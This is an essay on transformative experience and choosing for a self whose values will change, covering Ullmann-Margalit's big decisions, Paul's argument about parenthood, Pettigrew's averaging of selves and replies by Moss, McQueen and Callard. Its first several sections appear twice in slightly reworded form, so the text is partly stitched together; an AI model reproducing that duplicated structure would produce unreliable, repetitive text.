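# Transformative experience, aspiration and choosing for a self whose values will change

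## Choices that change the person who makes them

Some choices change what people care about, so they may judge the result by different values from those they held when they chose. Marriage, emigration, religious conversion and a new career can all have this effect. Such choices raise a problem for theories of rational decision, and most of the philosophical work on it follows L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*.

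In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. He had been right about how he would change, but his values changed too, so he now approved of the person he had not wanted to become. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he chose rightly, since it is unclear who is answering and on whose behalf.

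### How decision theory treats an ordinary choice

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. A utility function puts numbers on such rankings: the more a person values an outcome, the higher its number. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, combines these numbers with the person's beliefs about what is likely. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, introduces it with a learner driver who must decide whether to practise before her test. Suppose she values the four possible outcomes like this:

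| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She practises | 8 | 0 |
| She does not practise | 10 | 2 |

Practice is a chore, so it takes two points off either result. She thinks she has an 80% chance of passing if she practises and a 40% chance if she does not. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

- practising: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4
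- not practising: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

So she should practise. Now suppose that she comes to loathe practice, and it subtracts four points instead of two. Practising then scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4, and she should stay at home. The advice has reversed even though her beliefs are the same. She needs a utility function to do the calculation, and if hers is going to change, she has to know which one to use.

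One can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing any of the advice, just as one can convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing how hot anything is. It therefore makes sense to say that one gap between outcomes is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is four times as good as another.

People also disagree about what utilities are. Pettigrew takes them to be real features of a person's mind that the person can consult when deliberating, while many economists treat them as a summary of a person's choices. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, points out that on the economists' view, the decision to become a parent is rational so long as the person's preferences are consistent in the required way. Changing values are mainly a problem for people who want a theory they can use to deliberate.

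People also have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew's example is someone who enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would prefer to be a person who enjoys Handel and Virginia Woolf. His liking for spy fiction is a first-order preference, and his wish to have other tastes is a second-order preference. He might even despise himself for the snobbery of that wish, which would add a third order. Philosophers say that someone endorses a preference or a choice when he approves of it on reflection. The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story did not endorse a parent's preferences before he had them, but he did afterwards. "Self" is the usual word for a person as he is at a particular time, with the values he holds then, so the man has many selves although he is one person throughout.

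### Beliefs, pleasures and values

Changes in belief rarely cause this difficulty. Later beliefs usually rest on more evidence, so someone who knew what she would believe next year would normally do well to believe it already. She can ignore a later belief that has no such support. Pettigrew imagines having just swallowed magic mushrooms. He knows from experience that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

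The things that give a person pleasure can change too. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. He prefers sorbet early in the week but always prefers chocolate by Friday, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He cares about the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the flavour that gives it has changed. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, "and I hate it!" The joke works because he objects only to the taste, which would no longer bother him.

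The brother's reasoning is no longer a joke when it concerns a principle instead of a taste. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals might refuse a pill that would remove the objection, because she would then eat meat. Her refusal is sensible, since she values something that the pill would make her stop valuing. More ordinary events, such as emigration, can also change people's values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites the social psychologist Anat Bardi, whose research suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit those of the society they join.

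One could treat this kind of change as another version of the ice cream case, by supposing that the emigrant always values getting whatever she prefers at the time and that only the things that satisfy her have changed. Pettigrew objects with a counterexample. A writer, Chinara, badly wants to have written a novel and keeps wanting it through the years of work, but she expects the wish to fade once the book exists. She never has the finished novel while she still wants it, so on this view the project is worth nothing to her. Yet it hardly seems irrational to start. Pettigrew also objects that the view makes it too easy to give up one's values, since on this view a person has reason to make any change of values, however drastic, that would leave her better satisfied by her new standards. Both objections seem right to me as descriptions of what valuing involves.

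## Choices that change the person who makes them

Some choices change what a person cares about, so they may later judge the result by different values from the ones that led them to choose it. Marriage, emigration, religious conversion and a new career can all have this effect. Such choices raise a problem for theories of rational decision, and most of the philosophical work on it follows L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*.

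The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes, in a note to her paper *Big Decisions* (2006), a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had once they had children. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. He now approved of the kind of person he had earlier not wanted to become. He had predicted the change correctly, so his judgment differed because his values had changed. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he chose rightly, since it is unclear who is answering and on whose behalf.

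### How decision theory treats an ordinary choice

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. A utility function puts numbers on such rankings: the more a person values an outcome, the higher its number. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, combines these numbers with the person's beliefs about what is likely. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, introduces it with a learner driver who must decide whether to practise before a test. Suppose she values the four possible outcomes like this:

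| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She practises | 8 | 0 |
| She does not practise | 10 | 2 |

Practice is a chore, so it takes two points off either result. She thinks she has an 80% chance of passing if she practises and a 40% chance if she does not. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

- practising: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4
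- not practising: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

So she should practise. Now suppose she comes to loathe practice, and it subtracts four points instead of two. Practising then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4, and she should stay at home. The recommendation has reversed even though her beliefs are the same. The calculation needs a utility function, and if hers is going to change, she has to know which one to use.

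One can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant without changing any of the advice, much as one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing the temperature. It therefore makes sense to call one gap between outcomes twice as large as another, but not to call one outcome four times as good as another.

There is also a dispute about what utilities are. Pettigrew takes them to be real features of a person's mind, which the person can consult when deliberating, but many economists start from the choices a person makes. Villiger (2024) points out in *Transformative Experience* that, on the economists' approach, the decision to become a parent is rational as long as the person's preferences meet certain formal conditions. Changing values are mainly a problem for people who want a theory they can use to deliberate.

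People also have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew describes enjoying reality television and spy fiction while wishing to be someone who enjoys Handel and Virginia Woolf. His liking for spy fiction is a first-order preference, and his wish for other tastes is a second-order preference. Someone might also despise the snobbery of that wish, which would be a third-order preference. To endorse a preference or a choice is to approve of it on reflection. The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story endorsed a parent's preferences only after he had them. Philosophers use "self" for a person as he is at one time, with the values he holds then, so the father has many selves over his life while remaining one person.

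### Beliefs, pleasures and values

Changes in belief do not generally cause this difficulty. Later beliefs usually rest on more evidence, so someone who knew what she would believe next year would normally do well to believe it now. If a later belief lacks such support, she can ignore it. Pettigrew imagines having just eaten magic mushrooms and knowing from experience that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space. That gives him no reason to believe it now.

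What gives a person pleasure can change too. Someone offers on Monday to bring Pettigrew a tub of ice cream on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. He prefers sorbet early in the week and chocolate on Fridays. He should ask for chocolate, because he cares about the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that gives it has changed. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because his only objection to broccoli is the taste, which would no longer bother him once he liked it.

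The brother's reply would not be a joke if it concerned a principle instead of a taste. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals might refuse a pill that would remove the objection, because she would then end up eating meat. Her reply has the same form as his, but it is sensible because the pill would make her stop valuing something she values. More ordinary causes can also change a person's values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites the social psychologist Anat Bardi, whose research suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit those of the society they join.

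Pettigrew objects to treating this kind of change like the ice cream case. On that view, the emigrant values the same thing throughout, getting whatever she prefers at the time, and only the things that satisfy her change. In his counterexample, a writer named Chinara badly wants to have written a novel and will go on wanting it throughout the work, but she expects the wish to fade once the book exists. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, so on this view the project does nothing for her. Yet it hardly seems irrational to start. Pettigrew also objects that the view favours any change of values, however drastic, that leaves a person better satisfied by her new standards. Someone who would give up any value on those terms can't have held it very firmly.

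### Two kinds of transformation

Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformation. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns what something is like and could only have learned it by experiencing it. Her example is the durian, a pungent fruit. Crockett (2026) recounts in *Transformative Experience* that a person who has never tried one learns little from hearing that it smells like dead rats or that people either love it or despise it. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences, values or outlook. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both.

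An experience can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative. A first taste of durian doesn't change anyone's life goals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* puts a first taste of vegemite in the same class. Whether personal transformation can happen without epistemic transformation is more open to argument. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports R. A. Briggs's point that preferences can shift without any transformative experience. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, is an example. For years she wanted to play in a band, but then she stopped caring about music and the emotional side of life and turned to particle physics. Pettigrew mentions no new experience that taught her anything. Some readers of Paul would resist the separation, however. *Transformative Experiences and the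 Equivocation Objection* treats personally transformative experiences as a subclass of epistemically transformative ones. But this claim is only about experiences, so values could still change without a transformative experience.

The two kinds of transformative experience cause different problems. Someone who has never tasted durian lacks information. Blandine may have all the information she could want and still face a conflict between her past self, who longed to be a musician, and her present self, who does not. Paul argues that choices such as parenthood defeat the usual method of rational decision, and her argument draws on both problems.

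Many transformations are not choices. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, object that the literature dwells on people with the freedom and time to deliberate, when illness, war and accident change far more lives. They are surely right that these change more lives, but a person who falls ill does not have to decide beforehand whose values should settle the matter. Ullmann-Margalit leaves such cases out for that reason, requiring that the turning point come from something the person does.

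### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) uses grocery shopping to illustrate medium and small decisions. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision because the shopper has stable preferences, a budget and some idea of prices, and can weigh one thing against another. Taking one box of corn flakes from a row of identical boxes is a small decision. She has no reason to prefer any of them, so she simply picks. People may also have to pick when the stakes are high. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, gives the example of someone facing two doors that look the same, with a treasure behind one of them, who can do no better than pick.

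At the other end of the scale is what Ullmann-Margalit calls opting. An early version of her paper, published in the mid-1980s as *Opting*, gives it four features:

- The choice is likely to transform the core of the person's beliefs and values, fairly abruptly.
- The person cannot go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things, and believes that she has a real choice between live alternatives.
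- The option she rejects stays with her, as a shadow against which she measures the life she has.

Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who must become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Unlike the king, the young person does not have the option of carrying on with their existing life.

Converting and drifting each lack part of the awareness that opting requires. A convert knows that his life is about to change but feels compelled rather than free to choose. He also comes to see his old life as wrong, while someone who has opted may see it only as the option she didn't choose. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was closer to a convert when he went to live among the peasants. A change of religion is not always a conversion in this sense. The composer Gustav Mahler became a Christian to remove an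 obstacle to his career, which looks more like an ordinary decision or a case of opting. A person who drifts knows that she is making decisions but does not notice that any of them is big. She takes one small step after another and sees only in retrospect that they fixed the shape of her life. Some criminal careers apparently begin this way.

Ullmann-Margalit asks whether anyone can opt rationally. She starts from the usual idea that a rational act is the best way to satisfy one's desires, given one's beliefs, and calls these beliefs and desires a person's rationality base. Opting replaces one base with another, so the same life can be judged by two standards, one from before the choice and one from after. She considers the reply that decision theory already handles change, since a person who learns something can calculate her new probabilities from her old ones. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that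 opting is a deeper change, which alters how a person assigns value and what she counts as evidence, much as a drawing can suddenly look like a different object. The person cannot work out in advance what the new base will be, and must choose "from within the prison of his present rationality base".

The claim that people cannot foresee how a choice will change their preferences is too strong. The reluctant father foresaw his new preferences by watching his friends, but he had no way to settle the conflict between those preferences and the ones he already had.

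Ullmann-Margalit offered a further argument for that conflict in 2006. She held that reasons always operate inside some framework of values, so nobody can have reasons for choosing the framework itself. Ben-Menahem replies that this treats a person's values like the axioms of a geometry, though they are far less orderly. People revise a principle when they find that it leads to results they cannot accept, roughly as scientists revise a theory. That seems a fair description of how people criticise their own values, and it means that a chooser does not have to choose without reasons. But the father's earlier and later outlooks might both survive such criticism, and then he would still have two conflicting verdicts.

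In *Transformative Choices*, Chang is more sceptical about the challenge. She separates choices that lead to a transforming event later from choices that transform a person in the act of choosing. She finds the first kind in both Paul and Ullmann-Margalit, and suggests that it poses no problem for the standard approach.

Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational. "Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable, or just not mad, and her argument concerns only the first sense. She leaves open what opting reasonably would involve, but advises breaking the big decision into small, reversible steps where possible. A couple can live together before they marry. An academic with an offer from a country she has never seen can go for a term, then for a year with her family, and then decide.

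The advice is sensible, but the steps may not stay reversible. A year abroad gives the academic information about her future life, and it may also begin to turn her into someone who wants that life. By the time she decides, she may no longer hold the values that would have led her to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that no single coffee or dinner transforms two people in love, yet decades later they find they have become something they could not have imagined. Small steps taken knowingly can turn into drifting, and Ullmann-Margalit suspects that people sometimes pretend a big decision is a series of ordinary ones because they find it hard to face.

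### Who could be the judge

Pettigrew distinguishes a person's local utilities, which are what she values at a particular time, from her decision-making utilities, which are the ones she ought to use when she chooses. The remaining problem is what determines her decision-making utilities if her local utilities change. There are six main candidates, which the example of the reluctant father can help distinguish.

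- The present self, the man deciding whether to have a child. Standard decision theory, on the reading that Villiger reports, uses current preferences and nothing else, so a future change of values is no special problem. This man stays childless, however happy he would have been.
- A past self. If he had longed for children at twenty and lost the wish by thirty, the old longing might still have some claim on him. Blandine's years of wanting to be a musician raise the same question.
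- The future self, who has to live with the result. The father approves. But there is more than one possible future self, and the man who stayed childless might approve of that just as warmly.
- His higher-order view, meaning his preferences about which preferences to have. Ullmann-Margalit thought these crucial to the story. In his case they changed along with everything else: he first disapproved of a parent's preferences and later approved of them.
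- An average of his selves, which gives each some weight. This is Pettigrew's own answer, and it requires a way to set the weights.
- The objectively correct values, if there are any. A change of values would then be a change of opinion about what really matters, and a new parent who says that holding the baby taught her the importance of family could be literally right. Pettigrew agrees that this could in principle handle every case, but thinks it depends on an implausibly strong view of how objective values are.

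## Deciding whether to become a parent

The reluctant father in Ullmann-Margalit's story knew how he would change. L. A. Paul thinks that most people deciding whether to have a first child know far less. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), which had circulated online since at least 2013, describes a childless couple who are financially and physically able to have a child. They picture life with a child and life without one, and choose whichever they expect to find better. Paul argues that this method cannot produce a rational choice, whichever option they take, even though it seems responsible and guides for prospective parents recommend something like it.

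### Paul's argument

Her argument, which she developed in her 2014 book, has three premises:

- To choose between two lives by what they will be like, a person must give each a value, at least roughly.
- Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one, so she cannot know beforehand what value that life would have for her.
- Having the child may also replace the preferences by which she would have judged it.

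Paul isn't arguing for or against having children. Her conclusion applies equally to someone who stays childless because she expects to hate being a parent.

The argument also applies only to people who choose based on what their lives will be like. Someone who needs an heir, or more workers on the farm, can rationally have a child whatever parenthood turns out to be like. Paul accepts this but thinks few people in rich modern societies choose for such reasons. She also doubts that these reasons could settle the matter for someone who cares about the experience, because raising a child might be so wonderful or so miserable that it would outweigh everything else, including a wish to pass on one's genes.

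Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show that the value of becoming a parent can't be known in advance. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical facts about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Jackson used the case to argue about whether all facts are physical. Paul treats Mary's first sight of red as an epistemic transformation, like a first taste of durian. She adds that because Mary doesn't know what red will look like to her, she doesn't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, and so can't know the value of seeing it. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position, because nothing else resembles producing and holding one's own newborn, with the exhaustion and hormonal changes that go with it. The person could guess the right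 value only by luck.

Decision theorists have rules for people who have no idea how likely each outcome is. For example, a cautious diner choosing between steak and seafood in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the one whose worst version is less bad. Paul replies that the diner can do this only because he has eaten both before and knows how much he would mind a bad plate of either. The rules do not require probabilities, but they still require utilities, which a prospective parent does not have.

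The example that opens Paul's book shows the claim about changing preferences most clearly. As Paul (2019) retells it in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Dracula offers someone a single, irreversible chance to become a vampire. The vampires that person consults love their new lives and are sure that she would too, but the bite may have changed what they care about. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, quote a passage from the book about a neighbour who was a vegetarian and practised Buddhism before a vampire bit her against her will. Even she now says that she loves being a vampire. Her approval is good evidence that the life suits a vampire's preferences, but much weaker evidence that a vegetarian has reason to accept the offer. Parents' enthusiasm could have a similar source, and Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child sometimes changes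 people's preferences in its favour.

Some people who cannot have children grieve because they believe that parenthood would have given them the experiences they most wanted. Paul concludes that this grief is not rational, since they could not have known that parenthood would do so. She admits that some readers will find this offensive, and adds that the grief is not wrong or blameworthy. Many readers will be more confident that such grief makes sense than that Paul's premises are true, and they could reasonably take the example as a sign that people know more about parenthood beforehand than she allows.

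### The closet that everyone enjoys

Dougherty and colleagues argue that Mary's not knowing what red is like doesn't prevent her from estimating its value. In their example, a funfair has a Mystery Closet, where customers undergo an experience so rare that almost none of them has had it before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them report having valued it greatly. Entry is free. Mary doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured don't know what it is like, but they know enough to turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

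The example shows that a person can sometimes put a value on an experience she cannot imagine. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agrees with them about the closet. She replies that the closet's customers all agree about its value, while people who have had the same transformative experience often disagree widely.

Disagreement makes evidence harder to use, but the same difficulty arises with familiar experiences. Dougherty and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is very unclear how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste, although everyone knows what toothpaste is like. They make a similar point about Mary, who doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her. She is unsure which of several experiences she will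 have, much as someone under a grey sky is unsure whether he will walk home wet or dry, and decision theory is meant to handle that kind of uncertainty.

Knowing enough about the alternative can also make a choice rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites McKinnon's example of a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. That person may not know what life after transition will be like, but can rationally choose it because carrying on as before would be so bad. Few prospective parents are in that position, since most would have a good life without children.

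### How much a childless person can know

Other critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know beforehand. Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally by relying on what others say about the value of motherhood, even if she cannot imagine being a mother. Harman also denies that motherhood is unimaginable, since someone who has looked after a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent has some evidence of what it is like. Meena Krishnamurthy also argues that people can know what having a child is like from experiences of a similar type, which might include babysitting or raising a cat.

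Paul has two answers. In her 2015 paper she says that experience with other people's children is no guide, since many people dislike other people's children but love their own, and babysitters don't go through the hormonal changes of a new parent. Her answer to Harman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that someone with similar enough experience may know what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent would not be transformative for that person. This keeps her definition intact, but it means her argument applies to fewer people. A woman who half raised her brothers might be able to decide in the ordinary way, and finding out how many prospective parents are like her would require looking at what they have done.

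A prospective parent need not know everything about parenthood in advance. Dougherty and colleagues describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and watching them develop, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He cannot fully know what it is like to be a father, but he has some grounds for expecting to value it.

The philosopher Amy Kind treats imagination, too, as a matter of degree. Someone who can picture an evening of babysitting can build up from there towards parenthood, and people with better imaginations will get further. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly suggests that people often fail to foresee an experience because some detail never occurred to them. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. A description easily cures that sort of ignorance. Neither suggestion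 helps much with someone blind from birth who is wondering about sight, because he has nothing to build up from. A prospective parent has much more to build on, having already known love, responsibility and poor sleep.

Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings no less accurately for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This counts against the view that transformative choices pose a special problem of prediction, though people might be poor at predicting both. The finding also covers only feelings, not whether a person now wants to become someone who has them.

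Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, accepts for the sake of argument Paul's claims that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood is like and that the experience outweighs all other considerations. If so, he argues, a person needs to know only whether the experience will be good or bad, and she can predict that from facts about the experience and herself. For example, a "supertaster", who has unusually many and sensitive taste buds, can expect to dislike Vegemite, a very salty spread, without having tasted it.

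Sharadin applies this to parents, using depression as an example. Studies link depression in parents to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of children with such disorders report more stress and lower wellbeing. A prospective parent with depression therefore has some reason to expect a bad experience, though other facts about her might outweigh it. Paul could object that parenthood may change the traits the prediction is based on. Sharadin replies that such changes are partly predictable too. For example, adopting a puppy may make a selfish man less selfish, but it won't make him completely selfless.

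Facts of this kind are surely evidence, but knowing whether an experience will be good or bad is not enough to make the choice. A woman who expects to be happy with or without a child still has to ask which life would be better. The size of the possible loss also matters, because an experience that will probably be good can still be a poor choice if the less likely outcome is terrible.

### Probabilities for one's own utilities

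Pettigrew, who writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, handles this by treating his own future utilities as one more thing about which he is uncertain. He replaces the single outcome of becoming a parent with several more detailed ones: becoming a parent and valuing it at 10, or at 3, or at −12. He knows the utility of each detailed outcome, because the description includes it. He then needs only their probabilities, which he can estimate from what parents report. In his invented example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. Suppose that he would value staying childless at 0 and that his application to adopt is certain to succeed. The expected utility of applying is:

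0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8

So he should not apply, even though 70% of the parents in the example end up above zero, because the miserable minority lose more in total than the others gain. This result depends heavily on the proportions. If the middle group stays at 60%, applying becomes the better option once the share of miserable parents falls below about 26%.

Applications can fail, and Carel and Kidd point out that a couple can only decide to *try* for a child. The chance of failure adds another probability to the calculation without changing the method.

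The findings on parents are less clear-cut. The studies Paul reviews, dating from 1989 to 2013, mostly use surveys to compare parents with people who have no children. On many measures, parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average, although they seem to have higher highs as well as lower lows. People who never had children are about as satisfied as people whose children have grown up and left home. The sociologists Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon, in work from 2005 and 2008, compared parents by income, education, race, gender and marital status. They found no group in which parents reported better emotional wellbeing than non-parents, even among parents whose children had left home. Psychologists' results are more mixed. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found in 2004 that parents had lower wellbeing, while S. Katherine Nelson and colleagues found in 2013 that fathers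 were more satisfied with their lives than men without children, but that mothers had no such advantage.

Paul uses these findings to challenge the common assumption that most people gain from having children. She divides parents into the lucky, whose lives go better than they would have without a child, and the unlucky, whose lives go worse. She divides childless people in the same way. She finds little or no evidence that lucky parents are much more numerous than unlucky ones. That seems right, but the surveys don't establish the opposite either. They compare parents with other people, who may differ from them in health, money or what they want from life, rather than with the lives the same parents would have led without children. A lower average also wouldn't show that most parents lose. Most of Pettigrew's imaginary parents are lucky, even though their average is −0.8.

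Asking parents whether they regret having children would come closer to Paul's comparison, because it prompts them to consider the life they did not have. But they would answer as parents, and Harman discusses the worry that their reports are unreliable because they will think of how glad they are that their own children exist.

Better data could do much to answer Paul's claim that a childless person cannot know what value parenthood would have for her. But no survey could show whether she ought to base her choice on what her life will be like, or how she should choose when her preferences will change, which was the problem the reluctant father faced.

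Pettigrew's calculation has the same limit. The values of 10, 3 and −12 belong to people who are already parents. A childless man who uses them has already decided to give weight to the values of a self he may become, and has assumed that he can measure those values on the same scale as his own. Pettigrew defends both steps as part of his proposal to average over a person's selves.

### Moss's objection

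The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to how Pettigrew sets his probabilities. She holds that a degree of confidence, like a belief, can count as knowledge, and that it gives a person a reason to act only when it is knowledge. Suppose that half of people who go through childbirth call it miraculous. Suppose also, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does in explaining Moss's view, that the figure is only 10% among women who decline an epidural, an injection for pain relief. A pregnant woman who might decline one then does not know that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous. A prospective parent belongs to many such groups, by temperament, income, family support and much else, and cannot rule out that the figures for one of them are quite different from those for parents in general.

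On Moss's view, he may rely only on the vaguer claims that he does know. Perhaps he knows that between 20% and 40% of parents like him are miserable, and that 60% are in the middle group. The expected utility of having a child could then be anything from 1.4 to −3. Theories of rational choice disagree about such cases. Liberal theories permit any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so he may either have a child or remain childless. Conservative theories permit an option only if it is best on all of them, and neither choice meets that standard.

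Pettigrew points out that this objection doesn't apply only to new experiences. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial and made the other 2% much worse. She cannot rule out that her own patient belongs to some group with very different results. Moss's view implies that she therefore has no reason to rely on the 98% figure, which seems too strict.

He concedes, however, that he should not simply copy one statistic. He is moderately anxious and suspects that anxious people value parenthood differently, so he should consider how anxious parents might fare and give each possibility some weight. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that they fare like everyone else, or that 40% of them are at −12, 50% at 3 and 10% at 10. Averaging the two gives probabilities of 35%, 55% and 10%, and an expected utility of −1.55. He has not ruled anything out, but he has taken his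 doubts into account, and Pettigrew argues that this is enough to justify his confidence. Moss could still deny that he has knowledge, since some trait he never thought of may matter. But people rarely have such knowledge when they make important decisions, and it is hard to believe that almost all of those decisions are irrational.

### Whether relying on statistics is inauthentic

Paul has a different complaint about letting other parents' reports settle the matter. She describes Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the statistics are unfavourable. She also describes Anne, who lives in an imaginary world where the statistics favour parenthood, and who has a child because of them despite always having expected it to make her miserable. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. In her 2014 book she argues that people who set aside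 their own perspective do not own their decisions, and would face a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". In the 2019 summary she recommends consulting scientists, doctors, friends and relatives, but says that each person must weigh their advice from her own point of view. However, that point of view does not yet include knowing what parenthood is like.

Dougherty and colleagues do not find Anne bizarre. She changed her mind after receiving evidence about how well motherhood would satisfy her own preferences. They suspect that Paul conflates two ways in which a decision can be first-personal, imagining an experience for oneself and aiming to satisfy one's own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires the aim, but a person can pursue it with evidence from any source. Pettigrew contrasts a person who consults parents with someone who adopts the majority's moral opinion because he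 lacks the courage to follow his own. She is trying to find out about her own utilities, whereas he is not using the majority as evidence of what he himself values.

These replies seem right if a person's values will stay the same. Sally may learn from other people that she was wrong about what would make her happy, much as she might learn from a friend that she would dislike a film. The replies are less convincing if Anne's values will change. The statistics then predict the approval of a mother who no longer shares Anne's present concerns, and Anne could fairly say that she is being asked to serve somebody else's preferences. But she would have the same complaint if she could imagine motherhood perfectly, because the change in her values creates the conflict, however she learns about it.

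Paul requires more for authenticity than this. On Villiger's reading, Paul would call a choice inauthentic if the person making it had not imagined the outcome for herself, even if that person somehow knew exactly how much she would value it. It is hard to see why imagining the outcome should matter so much when the person already has the information it would provide.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

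Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether a woman wants to find out how much she would value life as a parent, since she cannot know this beforehand. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, quotes Paul's advice to choose parenthood "in order to discover who you'll become". Paul calls this discovery revelation, and its value does not depend on whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. A person can therefore rationally have a child because they want to make the discovery, or decline because they would prefer not to.

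Pettigrew doubts that this solves anything. The only way to discover what parenthood is like is to become a parent, so the new choice has the same outcomes as the old one. The woman must also disregard everything else she cares about in those outcomes. If that is allowed, he asks, why should she keep the value of discovery and not, for instance, the moral value of each outcome? Villiger reports a related criticism. Paul argued that the unknown experience of parenthood might swamp any reason a person already has, such as wanting an heir, but she has not explained why it could not swamp the value of discovery too.

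McQueen thinks it would not be enough for an expectant mother to say she chose to become pregnant because she wanted to discover what being a parent was like. She should also be able to mention a wish to love and care for a child, her ability to do so, or her partner's hopes. Her child may one day ask why she had them. Curiosity can be one of her reasons, but only a small one. Paul can accept much of this, because she allows that people may have reasons that do not concern their own future experience. But if those reasons decide the matter, revelation contributes very little to the choice.

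McQueen proposes that people instead decide based on their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and roles they endorse. A love of family life and looking after others gives someone reasons to have a child, while a love of travel, solitude and sleeping late gives them reasons not to. These reasons do not depend on predicting what parenthood will be like. They can also concern the child, and McQueen quotes Chang's remark that the choice is primarily about bringing a being into one's life and into the world.

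The reluctant father's love of solitude counted against having a child, but having one might remove that love. McQueen replies that people who act with integrity want their choices to express who they are now, and need not worry about later values that they can neither predict nor control. That may be a good answer for people who have no idea how they will change, but the father did have some idea, and following McQueen's advice, he would simply side with his present self. The philosopher Agnes Callard would object to treating his decision as something made in a single moment, since she sees becoming a parent as a long process of learning to value something new.

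Villiger notes that revelation is even less help to someone choosing between two transformative options. One of McQueen's examples is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Suppose she also wants a child and cannot do both. Either choice would teach her something she could not learn otherwise, and either would probably change what she cares about. Valuing discovery gives her a reason to prefer either option to staying as she is, but no reason to prefer one to the other. To judge which would reveal more, she would already have to know what they are like.

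## Learning to love music

Paul's childless couple have to choose between two lives, one of which they cannot yet judge. Agnes Callard thinks that people who come to value something new have usually begun learning to value it before they make any such choice, and that they continue learning afterwards. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, she calls this process aspiration and argues that it is rational. She defines it as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, 2019). An aspirant knows that she only partly understands the value she is after, so she has to learn more about it as she acquires it.

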